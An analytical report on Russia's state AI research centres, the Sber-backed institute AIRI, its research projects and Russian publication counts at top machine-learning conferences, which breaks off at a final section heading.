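# Russia's AI research centres, AIRI and the emigration of researchers after 2022

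## What are Russia's state-funded AI research centres, and what did the money buy?

The Russian government funds artificial intelligence research at a small number of universities and institutes, which it selects by competition and calls AI research centres. It chose the first six in October 2021. The Artificial Intelligence Research Institute (AIRI) opened in Moscow the same year with backing from Sber, the country's largest bank, which the state controls. Many researchers and engineers left Russia after it invaded Ukraine in February 2022.

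In the summer of 2019 the government signed an agreement with the bank Sber on developing AI, and soon afterwards it adopted a national AI strategy running to 2030, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Russia* (Gokhberg, Turovets and Vishnevsky, 2025). To carry out the strategy, it set up a federal project called "Artificial Intelligence", a programme with its own budget, responsible officials and yearly targets, which ran from 2021 to 2024. The Ministry of Economic Development planned to spend 31.5 billion rubles through the project, according to *Vyacheslav Fedulov*, Realnoe Vremya's report on a 2021 ministry briefing. Most of that was for start-ups, trials inside companies and similar work. Planned funding for the research centres was 7 billion rubles, part of it from industry. Sber later became an industrial partner of several centres.

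One of the project's main targets concerned papers at "A* conferences". Computer scientists publish much of their best work at conferences, and ICORE, an academic body, ranks these in classes with A* at the top. By ICORE's definition an A* conference is an A conference, already "excellent", that the field also recognises as a flagship. It need not have more citations. NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR are the best-known examples in machine learning. In the project's official plan, the Government Commission on Digital Development's *Passport of the Federal Project "Artificial Intelligence"* (2020), officials counted 33 such papers by Russian specialists in 2019 and set a target of 90 for 2024. (Russian documents sometimes have "A+" for the same class.)

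### The competition of 2021

Applications opened on 15 July 2021. The competition covered 14 areas, from tools for verifying AI systems to agriculture, as Skoltech's *Russian government announces competitive selection of AI research centers* (2021) set out. Thirty-six institutions applied and ITMO.NEWS put the shortlist at nine. A working group of 16 experts under Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Chernyshenko then picked six, as reported in ICT.Moscow's *Six AI Research Centers in Russia Chosen for Grants of $14 Million* (2021). Analysts at the American research organisation CNA saw "no unexpected winners" when they covered the result in CNA's *Artificial Intelligence in Russia*. The six were:

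- Skoltech, a graduate institute of science and technology in Moscow. Its centre combines physical models with machine learning and works on compressing large neural networks, with uses in oil extraction and in forecasting ice and emergencies.
- The Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology (MIPT), an elite physics and engineering university. Its centre builds applied AI systems, including ones for analysing natural language, which Kondratyev, Pivovarov and colleagues (2022), in *Prospects for Applying Artificial Intelligence in Applied Business Tasks*, describe among its main lines of work.
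- HSE University, which made its name in economics and social science. HSE University gives its centre's basic topics as self-supervised learning (training on unlabelled data), transfer learning, uncertainty estimation and lifelong learning.
- ITMO, a technical university in St Petersburg, whose centre has the name "Strong AI in Industry" and automates planning and design work for companies such as the oil producer Gazprom Neft.
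- Innopolis University, a young IT university in Tatarstan, which aims to build software platforms for business that Russia can export.
- The Ivannikov Institute for System Programming (ISP RAS), part of the Russian Academy of Sciences, which works on "trusted" AI.

### Terms of the grant

The government capped each centre's grant at 150.4 million rubles for 2021 and 250.6 million for each later year through 2024, as Kamalova reported in *Universities and organizations will receive grants to fund their AI research centers*. The caps add up to 902 million rubles per centre, less than the "up to 1 billion rubles" (about $14 million at the time) cited in official announcements. Six maximum grants would total 5.4 billion rubles, the state budget announced when the competition opened, so the government evidently planned to pay all six centres the maximum. A centre could spend the money on staff,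 software, equipment, outside services and travel to international conferences.

Institutions needed an industrial partner to apply. Skoltech explained at the time that the partner would decide what the centre should focus on and pay for that research. In its competition guidelines, the ministry defined a centre's end product as software, or software with hardware, at a high level of technological maturity. Deputy minister Vladislav Fedulov told reporters at the 2021 briefing that he wanted solutions businesses would use immediately, not "a pile of papers".

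The formal targets did not fit that wish very well. In the project's passport the six centres together had to produce, by 2024:

- 90 articles in first-quartile journals, the top quarter of the citation rankings;
- 90 papers at A* conferences, starting with 6 in 2021 and reaching 36 in 2024;
- 24 courses of lectures and seminars.

They also had to maintain at least six AI software frameworks, keep at least 30 doctoral students on their staff each year and bring in at least six industrial partners, or one per centre. None of these targets measures whether companies used what the centres produced. The conference target was also low, at fewer than four papers per centre per year. In the autumn of 2021, before the grants could have had any effect, HSE University expected its computer science faculty to present ten papers at that December's NeurIPS alone.

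### What the centres reported

In July 2023 Maxim Reshetnikov, the minister of economic development, met at ITMO with the directors of the six centres. He put the state's contribution at 5.4 billion rubles over four years and said the centres had attracted another 2.5 billion in private investment, which in his view showed they were economically viable (Skoltech, 2023).

That is more than was planned. The 2021 total of 7 billion rubles included extra-budgetary funding, which a centre has to raise from companies and other sources outside the state budget to supplement its grant. With 5.4 billion from the state, companies would have had to provide 1.6 billion, but Realnoe Vremya reported their share as a third of the total, or 2.3 billion. The two figures do not reconcile, but the centres had passed both by the middle of 2023, with a year and a half left. Calling this money "private" could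 mislead, since the partners include Sber and Gazprom Neft, which are both under state control. The minister's published remarks also did not separate cash from contributions in kind, such as data or engineers' time.

ITMO.NEWS credited the centres and their 26 industrial partners with launching about 50 applied solutions, three of which came with specific claims.

Skoltech's centre built software for Gazprom Neft that models an oil reservoir and learns from data. In its account of the July meeting, ITMO.NEWS said the software "reduces exploration and drilling expenses" and raises the oil yield. Skoltech more cautiously described a pilot version aimed at those savings, and the head of the centre, Evgeny Burnaev, expected commercial operation to begin the following year. Neither account included a figure for the savings.

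Innopolis University's product, AI Radiology, is a set of five services that look for disease in medical images, with a claimed accuracy of over 90%. This figure is hard to interpret on its own. If 95 scans in 100 are healthy, a program that labels every scan healthy is 95% accurate but finds nobody who is ill. Judging a diagnostic tool requires knowing how many sick patients it detects and how many healthy ones it wrongly flags, for which disease and on whose images, and the announcement included none of this.

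The most exact figures are for ITMO's FEDOT.Industrial, an open framework that automates the building of machine-learning models for industry. ITMO.NEWS reported in 2023 that a planning system developed with it can raise efficiency by up to 30% and cut the staff hours needed for planning by a factor of 16 to 20. In the spring of 2022, Alexander Boukhanovsky, who supervises the ITMO centre, had told ITMO.NEWS that a system his team was still designing with Gazprom Neft would improve planning efficiency by a third and cut labour costs by a factor of 16 to 20. The 2023 figures are most likely this forecast repeated as a result, as the university did not mention any measurement made in between.

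So the claims for all three products come from the developers or from officials repeating them, and none of the figures comes from a named customer or outside laboratory. The software may still be good, since companies that keep paying for joint work presumably get something from it. HSE University said in *HSE'S Achievements in AI Presented at AIJ* that its partners had grown from three firms in finance, telecoms and IT to include others in tourism, transport safety and manufacturing by 2024. The grants also paid for things that are easier to verify than efficiency figures, including new degree programmes such as ITMO's master's course in industrial AI.

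There appears to be no public independent evaluation of the centres, and no published audit by the Accounts Chamber, Russia's state auditor. Instead, the centres presented their yearly results to a working group under Chernyshenko, who had also chaired their selection. In November 2023 three of them reported to Digital Economy, a non-profit organisation that works with the government on technology policy, which planned to use the information in an analytical report, according to its *Innopolis University, ITMO and HSE Presented the Results of AI Research* (2023). The Ministry of Science and Higher Education's *In 2024 Publications on Artificial Intelligence Exceeded Control Values* says that Russia beat the federal project's targets for papers, but those figures are national totals and the ministry was assessing its own work.

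### The second wave

By March 2023 the organisers were planning another round of centres. These would be tied to particular industries, to correct the first six centres' focus on basic research only, according to Digital Economy's *Concept for the Selection of AI Research Centres Presented* (2023). The criticism is odd, because the first centres' guidelines had demanded mature software, and four months later Reshetnikov praised the same centres for their products. The explanation may be scale. Sergei Astakhov, who worked on the centres at the government's Analytical Center, stressed that the new ones would have to deliver solutions ready for mass adoption, while much of what the first six could show was still at the pilot stage. The organisers also hoped to discourage industry data scientists from emigrating.

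Institutions from the first wave could not enter the competition. The government announced six winners on 27 December 2023. Novosibirsk State University's *NSU Receives Grant to Create "Smart City" Artificial Intelligence Center* lists four of them: NSU itself, St Petersburg State University, the nuclear university MEPhI and Lobachevsky University in Nizhny Novgorod. NSU's centre, which won in the category of construction and the urban environment, has a budget of more than 900 million rubles over three years. Partners led by Sber and the telecoms company Rostelecom provide a third of it.

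St Petersburg State University won in "Digital Industry", with a grant of over 625 million rubles for 2023–2026. According to one of the partner companies, in ITPS's *St. Petersburg State University will develop a strong AI platform* (2024), the university is to build a platform that merges data from thousands of sensors at an industrial site and lets staff talk to the production system by voice. Chernyshenko later listed the fields covered by the whole wave as healthcare, transport, industry and smart cities.

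### The third wave and the return to basic research

The first grants ended in 2024, and in June 2025 the government picked seven centres for a third wave. ITMO.NEWS counted 19 applications from 10 regions, fewer than before. According to HSE University's *AI Research Centre*, the winners were the six centres chosen in 2021 and Lomonosov Moscow State University. Skoltech (2025) reported that each centre receives about 301 million rubles for 2025 and 375 million for 2026, and that industrial partners must cover at least 30% of the budget every year. ITMO's partners promised another 340 million, which brings that centre's total to more than a billion rubles.

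| | First wave | Second wave | Third wave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decided | October 2021 | December 2023 | June 2025 |
| Centres | 6 | 6 | 7 |
| State grant per centre, million rubles | about 900 | about 600–625 (two centres) | 676 |
| Years of funding | 4 | about 3 | 2 |
| Per centre per year, million rubles | 225 | about 200 | 338 |

A third-wave centre thus gets about 50% more per year than a first-wave centre did. Part of that gap arises because the first wave's average includes a small payment for the last months of 2021. Compared with the first wave's full-year cap of 250.6 million, the increase is 35%. These figures are not adjusted for inflation, and three years of 10% inflation would cancel nearly all of that 35%.

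Official language about the centres changed more than their budgets did. Deputy Prime Minister Chernyshenko said that President Vladimir Putin and Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin wanted more emphasis on fundamental AI research, and he cited a presidential goal of at least 450 papers at A* conferences by 2030. Four years earlier, a deputy minister had warned against piles of papers. Chernyshenko also called the centres an excellent investment and said they were responsible for nearly half of the country's AI research, but he did not explain how that share was calculated.

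The turn to basic research is partial, since the partners still pay and still expect software. Skoltech's new programme centres on a library of AI agents for engineering work, which would find data, produce technical drawings and check them. Trials in the oil and gas industry are due to finish in 2026. Skoltech's early estimate is that the system could halve software testing time and cut design costs by up to 30%. HSE's plan is closer to what most academics would call basic research. It covers new model architectures and cheaper ways to train, run and adapt large models.

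"Strong AI", a phrase used in all three waves, usually means a system with human-level general abilities. The centres use it more loosely. In 2021 ITMO defined it as AI that can match the creative work of a professional, such as an engineer or a manager. By 2025 its researchers associated it with versatility, understanding of context and self-improvement, which they hope to get from many interacting agents. St Petersburg's sensor platform is also called strong AI.

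"Trustworthy" or "trusted" AI has a more concrete meaning, closer to software security than to ethics. The 2020 passport called the relevant area "trusted system software" for AI and listed ethics separately. ISP RAS took this area on in the first wave. The national AI portal lists it under *Research* as the centre for trusted AI, and a team including its director, Arutyun Avetisyan, wrote a paper on the challenges of trusted AI for *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Technologies* (2022), a special issue of the academy's journal *Doklady* on the centres' results. HSE's third-wave programme puts "safety, trust and explainability" under one heading, which covers methods for protecting models from attack and manipulation. Skoltech's work includes reducing hallucinations, the confident-sounding false statements that language models produce. Any bank or oil company would want these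 ordinary reliability problems solved before it relied on such a model. Neither HSE nor Skoltech lists among its aims finding out how people could keep control of systems far more capable than today's, the question that occupies much of the AI safety field elsewhere.

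## What is AIRI, and how does it depend on Sber?

AIRI is an autonomous non-profit organisation, not one of the government's research centres. This Russian legal form has no members or shareholders. Founders contribute property and supervise the organisation, but they do not own it and cannot take profits out. OpenSanctions, a database that merges company registers with sanctions lists, records this legal form but also labels AIRI a state-owned enterprise. That label, which probably comes from the US sanctions list, is legally wrong, though the state does control AIRI's main backer. AIRI counts 2021 as its first year, but its registration number includes the year 2020, so the legal entity is slightly older.

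OpenSanctions lists three past and present general directors of AIRI: Maxim Eremenko, Leonid Zhukov and Ivan Oseledets, who runs it today. Eremenko is a vice-president of Sberbank and head of its department for AI and machine learning, according to Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *Young Scientists from 10 Regions Presented 32 AI Projects* (2026). Oseledets, a mathematician, is also a professor at Skoltech and dean of the AI faculty at Lomonosov Moscow State University. Both institutions host federal research centres, and Evgeny Burnaev, the head of Skoltech's centre, was also leading a group at AIRI in 2024. These overlaps often make it hard to credit a result to AIRI alone.

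AIRI's total spending is not public, nor is the share that comes from Sber. Its website has a mission statement on the front page but doesn't list founders or funders. Its 2024 annual report is more than 100 pages long but has no chapter on finance. Outsiders therefore can't calculate how much AIRI spends per paper, though they can calculate the grant money per paper for the federal centres.

The United States sanctioned AIRI on 23 August 2024, among nearly 400 people and organisations. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *As Russia Feels Effects of Multilateral Sanctions Campaign, Treasury Takes Further Action* gives the reason that AIRI does AI research and "has developed neural networks related to unmanned vehicles". It does not name a project or a military customer. The formal ground was that AIRI works in Russia's technology sector.

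### Growth and new laboratories

AIRI doubled its staff to more than 200 people in 2024, Oseledets wrote in its *Annual report* for that year. He said many of them had come from abroad to join, but gave no number. The institute had 31 group leaders, in fields from robotics and video generation to bioinformatics and brain interfaces, and reported 236 publications. Its new partners included the digital arms of the truck maker KAMAZ and the petrochemicals company Sibur.

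In July 2026 AIRI announced two joint laboratories with regional universities. One is a venture with Sber and Ural Federal University in Yekaterinburg. Its staff will use sensor data to predict industrial equipment failures and detect abnormal processes early, then test the methods at partners' plants, according to CNews' *AIRI, Sberbank and UrFU Opened a Laboratory for AI in Industry* (2026).

The second is a small joint laboratory with Novosibirsk State University. It will have eight staff, five from AIRI and three from the university, plus 20 to 30 students, according to Novosibirsk News' *NSU and AIRI Are Creating a Joint AI Laboratory for Controlling Robots* (2026). It will cover five subjects, including equipment diagnostics, swarms of robots and generative models for medicine, with fewer than two staff members for each. The plan is to have software prototypes after one year and working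 prototypes of the technology after three. Sber did not sign this agreement, but it is a leading partner of the university's own research centre.

### How work passes between AIRI and Sber

AIRI's ties to Sber are clearest in medicine. In 2024 AIRI and the company SberMedAI built an assistant for the mobile app of SberHealth, Sber's healthcare business. The assistant runs on Sber's language model, GigaChat. It suggests which specialist to see and explains test results.

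Oseledets described how AIRI built such a system in *Science Must Remain International*, an October 2026 interview with Vedomosti&, a partner supplement of the business newspaper Vedomosti. Doctors acted out consultations in pairs, with one playing a patient with a given diagnosis. AIRI collected about 2,000 chains of reasoning from these conversations and used them to design a six-stage process with 16 agents, which are separate AI components that each handle part of the task. SberHealth was using the system in 2025. Oseledets did not give its accuracy or the number of patients.

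AIRI's projects can also improve Sber's language model, GigaChat, even if no customer uses them directly. With Sberbank's support, AIRI develops a family of small language models called Optimal Cognitive Core (OCC). These models generated synthetic training data for GigaChat 4 Ultra, according to CNews' *AIRI Presented an Economical Text Model for Agent Tasks* (2026).

Sber counts AIRI's papers together with its own, with no breakdown between the two. They published 440 papers in 2025, about half of them in leading international journals and proceedings, according to the AI Alliance's *Sberbank Summarized the Company's Research Activities in 2025* (2026). AIRI is Sber's closest academic partner, but Sber also works with more than 600 scientists at 11 research centres.

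AIRI's criteria for choosing projects favour this kind of exchange. It looks for work that can both appear at a top conference and benefit a business, which it calls "applied AGI" (artificial general intelligence). The study should have a "functional customer", who analyses the likely business impact beforehand. AIRI also has a newer consulting arm that helps companies judge whether a method suits their problem. It runs this arm with GigaAcademy, which shares the "Giga" name of Sber's AI products.

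AIRI also gives young researchers a route into Sber. At its 2026 summer school, which Sber and the classifieds company Avito supported, 84 young researchers worked with 63 scientists and mentors and could get career advice from both companies. Eremenko, the former AIRI director, said participants could use the school to assess their prospects at Sber.

AIRI probably depends on Sber most in applied work like this. Its better-known academic papers start from general questions about neural networks, and their experiments use public data or foreign models that anyone can download.

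### Memory tokens for long texts

The best known is about reading long texts. A transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In its central operation, self-attention, it compares each token with the others, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the work. Bulatov, Kuratov and Burtsev (2022), in *Recurrent Memory Transformer*, avoided this by cutting the text into segments and carrying a small memory from one to the next:

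1. The model takes the first segment and adds a few memory tokens at the start and the same number at the end. A memory token does not stand for a word. It is a list of numbers that the model can fill as it likes.
2. The tokens of the text read from the memory at the start. The memory tokens at the end look back over the whole segment and take in what is worth keeping.
3. The updated tokens from the end become the memory for the next segment, at both its start and its end.
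4. The model repeats this until the text runs out.

Models of this kind need memory tokens at both ends because each token can only use information from earlier tokens. The words can read the memory tokens at the start but not those at the end, and only the tokens at the end can collect information from the words.

Full self-attention over a text of 5,000 tokens needs about 25 million comparisons. If the text is split into ten segments of 500 tokens, with ten memory tokens at each end of each segment, the model makes ten times 520², or about 2.7 million. However, it has to process the segments in order, and it loses any earlier information it did not store.

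During training, the model learns what to store. When it makes a mistake in a late segment, the correction travels back through the memory tokens into up to four earlier segments in these experiments. Going back further takes a lot of computer memory.

The researchers mainly compared their model with Transformer-XL, which also processes its input in segments but keeps a cache of past results for every layer of the network. In one test, the models had to copy a sequence, with the original and the copy totalling 360 tokens. As the researchers divided it into more segments, Transformer-XL did no better than a model without memory, while their model still solved the task perfectly. When they used longer sequences without increasing the memory, their model's performance began to decline after 720 tokens. Transformer-XL did better in one setting of another task, which involved looking up a value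 by its key across five segments. The two performed about equally on ordinary English text, though the new model needed less memory.

These tests were small, and copying a string is much easier than understanding a book, but the idea has lasted. Oseledets cites the trio's research as an example of Russian results that underlie work around the world. Two citations are not enough to prove his claim, but *Pretraining Recurrent Networks without Recurrence* (2026) and *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) both cite the trio's paper, and the second also cites a successor by the same group.

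AIRI shares the credit with MIPT, where all three authors worked in a laboratory. Only Kuratov and Burtsev also listed AIRI as an affiliation. Burtsev has since left Russia, while Kuratov was leading AIRI's group on models with memory in 2024.

### Separating the features inside a model

A second line of research is interpretability, which tries to work out what a neural network is computing. Single neurons are hard to interpret because one often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore train a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites the model's internal activity as a sum of a few "features" from a large dictionary. Ideally, each feature matches one concept.

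In practice, many of the features that sparse autoencoders learn break down into combinations of simpler ones, as *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) showed. *OrtSAE* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2025) tries to fix two faults. In "composition", the autoencoder learns one feature for "red square" instead of separate ones for "red" and "square". In "absorption", a feature for "starts with E" fires on every such word except "elephant", because a separate elephant feature covers that word. Three of OrtSAE's six authors, including Oseledets, lead groups at AIRI.

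Both faults leave the dictionary with features that point in similar directions. The remedy is to add a penalty for similarity to the training objective:

$$L = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{1}{|C_k|}\sum_{i\in C_k}\Big(\max_{j\in C_k,\, j\neq i}\cos(w_i,w_j)\Big)^2$$

Here w is the direction of a feature, and the cosine of two directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. At each training step the program shuffles the 65,536 features into K = 8 groups C of 8,192. For each feature, it finds the most similar other feature in the group and squares the cosine between them, then averages these squares. Working in groups avoids comparing every feature with every other. Training one autoencoder takes about ten hours on a single Nvidia H100 chip, so a laboratory with little computing power can do this research.

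In the main experiment, on Google's small model Gemma-2-2B, the penalty cut absorption by 65% and composition by 15% compared with a standard autoencoder. It also improved performance by 6% on a test of removing misleading associations, such as between gender and profession. Korznikov and colleagues found that 9% of their features had no close match among the standard autoencoder's features, while 1.5% of the standard autoencoder's features had no close match among theirs. The abstract loosely describes this result as "9% more distinct features".

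They repeated the comparison on a later layer of Gemma and on Meta's Llama-3-8B, and included a rival method, the Matryoshka autoencoder, which learns broad and narrow features at separate levels:

| Gemma-2-2B / Llama-3-8B | Standard (BatchTopK) | Matryoshka | OrtSAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absorption (lower is better) | 0.220 / 0.148 | 0.015 / 0.022 | 0.095 / 0.070 |
| Composition (lower is better) | 0.490 / 0.461 | 0.349 / 0.323 | 0.340 / 0.316 |
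| Removing misleading associations (higher is better) | 0.308 / 0.103 | 0.385 / 0.191 | 0.322 / 0.151 |
| Share of activity reconstructed (higher is better) | 0.843 / 0.769 | 0.811 / 0.722 | 0.836 / 0.762 |

OrtSAE roughly halves absorption here, but Matryoshka nearly eliminates it and does better at removing misleading associations. OrtSAE reconstructs the model's activity more faithfully and needs less computation to train, since Matryoshka adds about 50%. The composition scores are weaker evidence than they look, because the test measures how well a smaller dictionary can rebuild the features, and features that training has pushed apart are harder to rebuild almost by construction. *OrtSAE* is in the programme of ICLR 2026, one of the field's top conferences.

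### CADENA and the small OCC models

When Vedomosti& asked for measurable results, Oseledets chose two more applied projects. One, *CADENA* (Kabisov, Savrasov and colleagues, 2026), turns a 3D scan of a machine part into an editable engineering model. It works one operation at a time, whereas most such systems write the whole design program at once. The software draws the target shape in green and the part built so far in red, from eight angles, so green areas show what is missing and red areas show what should not be there. The model uses this image and a hint about where to work to choose the next operation, such as drilling a hole or rounding an edge. The software carries it out, and the cycle repeats.

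Oseledets said that CADENA recovers 91% of the volume on the BenchCAD test, compared with 71% for leading foreign models and 75% for specialised ones. The specialised models are the fairer comparison, because general models are not trained specifically for this job. Kabisov and colleagues also report the best results on four other datasets, one of which they compiled themselves. But they warn that volume is a poor measure for this task, because a many-sided block can fill nearly the same space as a cylinder and still be the wrong design. They introduced a stricter score that compares surfaces. The supplement's editors wrongly described CADENA to readers as a brand of television equipment and cables, so they are unlikely to have checked the numbers.

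In *CADFather* (2026), an AI assistant uses CADENA as one of several tools and picks the most promising of its attempts.

Oseledets credits CADENA to Anton Konushin's team, AIRI's FusionBrain laboratory and SberAI. The paper lists FusionBrain as an affiliation but doesn't mention AIRI or Sber. Konushin, who led a group at AIRI in 2024, is listed under Moscow State University and "AXXX, Moscow". "AXXX" may be a stand-in for AIRI, whose name has been awkward to print since the sanctions. A count of AIRI's papers based on a search for its name would miss this one.

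The other project is OCC-RAG, two language models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), which is tiny by current standards. They answer questions only from a text that the user supplies, cite the passages they rely on and decline to answer if the text is not sufficient. *OCC-RAG* (2026) reports that the models beat others with under 4 billion parameters and are competitive with much larger ones. Oseledets said they match models two to six times their size on certain tasks and tests.

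In November 2026 AIRI added OCC-4B to its models. It has 4 billion parameters and is built for agent work, which means talking to a user while using search and other tools over many steps. The model can reason before it acts or skip the reasoning to save time, and AIRI recommends skipping it by default. AIRI told CNews that OCC-4B beats Alibaba's Qwen3.5 of the same size on ten tests suited to agent work.

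### The claimed gap with China

Oseledets told Vedomosti& that China is about half a year behind the United States in foundation models, the large general-purpose models that others build on, and that Russia is a few months behind China. He thinks Russia could catch up with China by the end of 2027, and small models are part of his argument.

He did not cite a benchmark for any of this. Even if the gap is only three months, Russian developers would have to make 18 months' worth of Chinese progress in the remaining 15 to close it, which means moving 20% faster than China.

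A year earlier, Sber's first deputy chief executive, Alexander Vedyakhin, was more cautious. He put the United States and China six to nine months ahead of Russia and other countries with their own models (Fabrichnaya and Bryanski, 2025, *New AI club to bestow nuclear-like power, says Russian tech boss*). Oseledets's two gaps add up to about nine months between Russia and the United States. Together, the estimates suggest that Russia has kept pace with the American leaders without gaining on them. Vedyakhin was inconsistent too, because he also called Sber's GigaChat Ultra Preview, new that month, the equal of "ChatGPT 5.0", a model then about three months old.

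There appear to be no independent comparisons between Chinese models and the current models of Sber and Yandex, Russia's other main developer. Outsiders could test Sber's GigaChat Ultra Preview, which is open for anyone to use, by running it on established benchmarks and checking when a Chinese model first reached the same score. AIRI has compared its models with Qwen, a Chinese model, but it ran the comparisons itself, on tasks it had trained its models for. A good 4-billion-parameter model is also little evidence of who can build the largest ones.

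The two men also disagree about what will decide the race. Oseledets is counting on Russia's mathematical tradition, more efficient methods and a research community that by his rough estimate has grown tenfold since 2021. Vedyakhin also hopes skill will make up for Russia's smaller numbers, but he expects the gap in computing power to widen, largely because of sanctions. Better methods would have to more than make up for that gap for Oseledets to be right about 2027.

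## How much does Russia publish at the leading machine-learning conferences?

Russian institutions published 560 papers at ten A* conferences on AI between 2020 and 2025, or about 93 a year, which puts Russia 20th in the world. The figures come from "BRICS and AI", a study that HSE University's Scientometrics Center released in September 2026. No fuller public count appears to exist.

### The HSE study

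HSE took its ten conferences from the A* class of ICORE's 2026 ranking. According to Skoltech (2026), they cover AI in general, machine learning, computer vision and language processing, and the data come from Scopus, a commercial database of scientific publications. Country counts like this one use affiliation, the institution an author names on the paper, so a Russian at a Swiss university counts for Switzerland.

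Within BRICS, the group of large emerging economies, only China and India published more than Russia, according to Channel Five's *Russia Entered the Top Three BRICS Countries by Number of AI Studies* (2026). Russia's 20th place in the world ranking is less impressive than it sounds, because many of the 195 countries covered do hardly any research in the field. The significance of third place in BRICS depends on which members HSE counted. HSE elsewhere lists ten current members, including the United Arab Emirates, whose AI university in Abu Dhabi, MBZUAI, publishes heavily at these conferences. If HSE counted only the five older members, Russia's rivals for third place were Brazil and South Africa.

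The 560 papers had collected more than 12,300 citations, about 22 each. HSE also gives Russia a score of 3.59 for "international citation", higher than India's. Channel Five does not define the score, but it is most likely Scopus's field-weighted citation impact, which divides a paper's citations by the average for papers of the same field, year and type. If so, Russian papers were cited 3.59 times as often as the world average. But that average would include papers from thousands of minor conferences, so papers at the ten best should exceed it whatever country they come from. The comparison with India is fairer because both countries' papers come from the same ten conferences, though a few very popular papers can still raise the average of a set as small as 560.

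HSE describes Russia as traditionally strong in theoretical computer science, with optimisation and the mathematics of machine learning at the core. Russia ranks first in BRICS in formal concept analysis, a small subject that sorts objects into hierarchies by shared attributes, and second in 23 other topics. Izvestia's *Speech Technologies and Computer Vision Became Leading Branches of AI Science in Russia* (2026) lists the two fields in its title as strengths and calls language processing less competitive. Both lists can be right if one ranks narrow topics and the other ranks broad fields. The weakness in language processing is more awkward, because Sber and Yandex sell language models, which are based on that field.

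*US Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, which uses figures from the Australian think tank ASPI, however, ranks Russia comparatively low in AI research and puts this down partly to geopolitics. Iran does well in the same data, notably in machine learning and language processing. ASPI looks at highly cited papers wherever they appear, so a country that publishes mainly in journals can rank high in its data but barely appear at HSE's ten conferences.

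### Skoltech's share

Skoltech used the HSE study to declare itself the leading Russian university. It claimed about 20% of the country's "contribution" for 2020 to 2025, over 27% more than the next university, which would have just under 16%. The ranking covers only universities, so AIRI or a company could still be ahead.

In the same announcement, Skoltech claims more than 300 A* papers for 2020 to 2026, but 20% of 560 is 112. The two figures cover different years, possibly cover different lists of conferences, and were probably counted differently.

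Papers with several institutions are usually counted in one of two ways. Full counting credits each institution, and each country, with one whole paper. Fractional counting divides the paper equally among the institutions. For a paper from Skoltech, AIRI and ETH Zurich, full counting gives Russia one paper and fractional counting gives it two thirds. Skoltech does not say which method it used for its 20%, though the word "contribution" suggests fractional counting.

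The extra year explains little of the gap between 300 papers and 112. If Skoltech published the same number every year, it would have published about 257 papers in six years, still more than twice 112. Even if 2026 was an unusually good year with 60 papers, the other six years would account for 240.

A wider list of conferences could explain more of the gap, but is unlikely to explain all of it. Skoltech would need about 145 papers at A* AI conferences outside HSE's ten, more than it had at those ten. HSE's selection covers the main fields and very probably includes the biggest conferences.

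Fractional counting could close the gap almost by itself. Suppose that 560 is the full number of papers with a Russian author. Let *a* be the average Russian part of such a paper and *b* the average Skoltech part of a paper with a Skoltech author. If Skoltech has 20% of the fractional credit, the number of papers with at least one Skoltech author is

$$N = \frac{0.20 \times 560 \times a}{b} = 112\,\frac{a}{b}$$

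If *a* is 70% and *b* is 30%, N is 261, close to the 257 needed. Both percentages are guesses, but 30% is realistic for an institute whose senior people also work at AIRI or Moscow State University and write papers with colleagues abroad.

The same arithmetic bears on an older claim. In October 2021 Skoltech's president, Alexander Kuleshov, said its researchers accounted for nearly 40% of all Russian A* publications on AI (Skoltech (2021) published his remarks when it won its grant). Set beside the 20% of 2026, this looks like a collapse. But 257 papers out of 560 would be 46%, so if Kuleshov was using full counting, Skoltech's share may not have fallen at all. It may also have fallen because others grew, AIRI above all, which had barely started in 2021. I

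would take real decline as only one of several explanations until Skoltech publishes both shares by one method.

### Other institutions' totals

| | Period | Papers | Conferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of Russia (HSE study) | 2020–2025 | 560 | ten A* conferences on AI |
| Skoltech | 2020–2026 | over 300 | A*, AI and machine learning |
| AIRI | 2024 | 90 | A and A*, including 17 papers at NeurIPS |
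| Yandex Research | 2025 | 15 | NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR |
| Sber AI Lab | 2025 | over a dozen | A* |

All figures except those in the first row come from the institutions themselves. Yandex Research, the technology company's research arm, had seven papers at ICML in 2025, five at NeurIPS and three at ICLR. The figure for Sber AI Lab, a group inside the bank, counts only the posters that HSE University said the lab planned to bring to a Russian conference that autumn, so the lab's real total could be higher.

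The table's four institutions total roughly 160 papers a year, while HSE's average for the whole country is 93. The total is higher partly because AIRI includes class A conferences, which are more numerous and easier to get into, and partly because each institution counts joint papers as its own. The figures also cover different years.

HSE University reports that its computer scientists presented work in 2026 at ICLR in Rio de Janeiro and at ICML in Seoul, where several projects received a Spotlight, a distinction given to a small share of accepted papers. The university's *Speed, Precision, and Self-Correction* describes one of these projects, which generalises Muon, a popular method for adjusting a network's parameters during training. HSE researchers and students also presented papers at EMNLP, a leading conference on language processing, according to Vedomosti's *Researchers and Students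 of HSE's Faculty of Computer Science Presented Papers at EMNLP* (2026).

### What a six-year total hides

HSE's 560 papers include two years before the invasion and almost four years after it. No yearly breakdown seems to be public. The only earlier figure to start from is the 33 papers that officials counted for 2019, and very different histories would lead from there to the same total. Both rows below are invented:

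| | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady growth of 31% a year | 43 | 56 | 74 | 96 | 126 | 165 | 560 |
| Growth, then decline after the invasion | 80 | 120 | 110 | 90 | 80 | 80 | 560 |

To reach the presidential goal of 450 papers in 2030, Russia would need to increase its output by 22% a year in the first case and 41% in the second. It would comfortably meet the federal project's target of 90 papers for 2024 in the first case but miss it in the second, at least by the count of papers at HSE's ten conferences.

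Russia could publish more papers at these conferences and still account for a smaller share of the total. NeurIPS accepted about 1,900 papers in 2020 and about 5,300 in 2025, so a country had to nearly triple its output there to keep the same share.

It is also unclear how many of the 560 papers were in the conferences' main programmes. Marina Krasnova, managing partner of Union Group, told the Russian press that almost three quarters of the Russian papers were. If she was describing HSE's data, about 420 papers, or 70 a year, passed the hardest selection, and the rest were probably at workshops and other side events.

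### How the state counts papers

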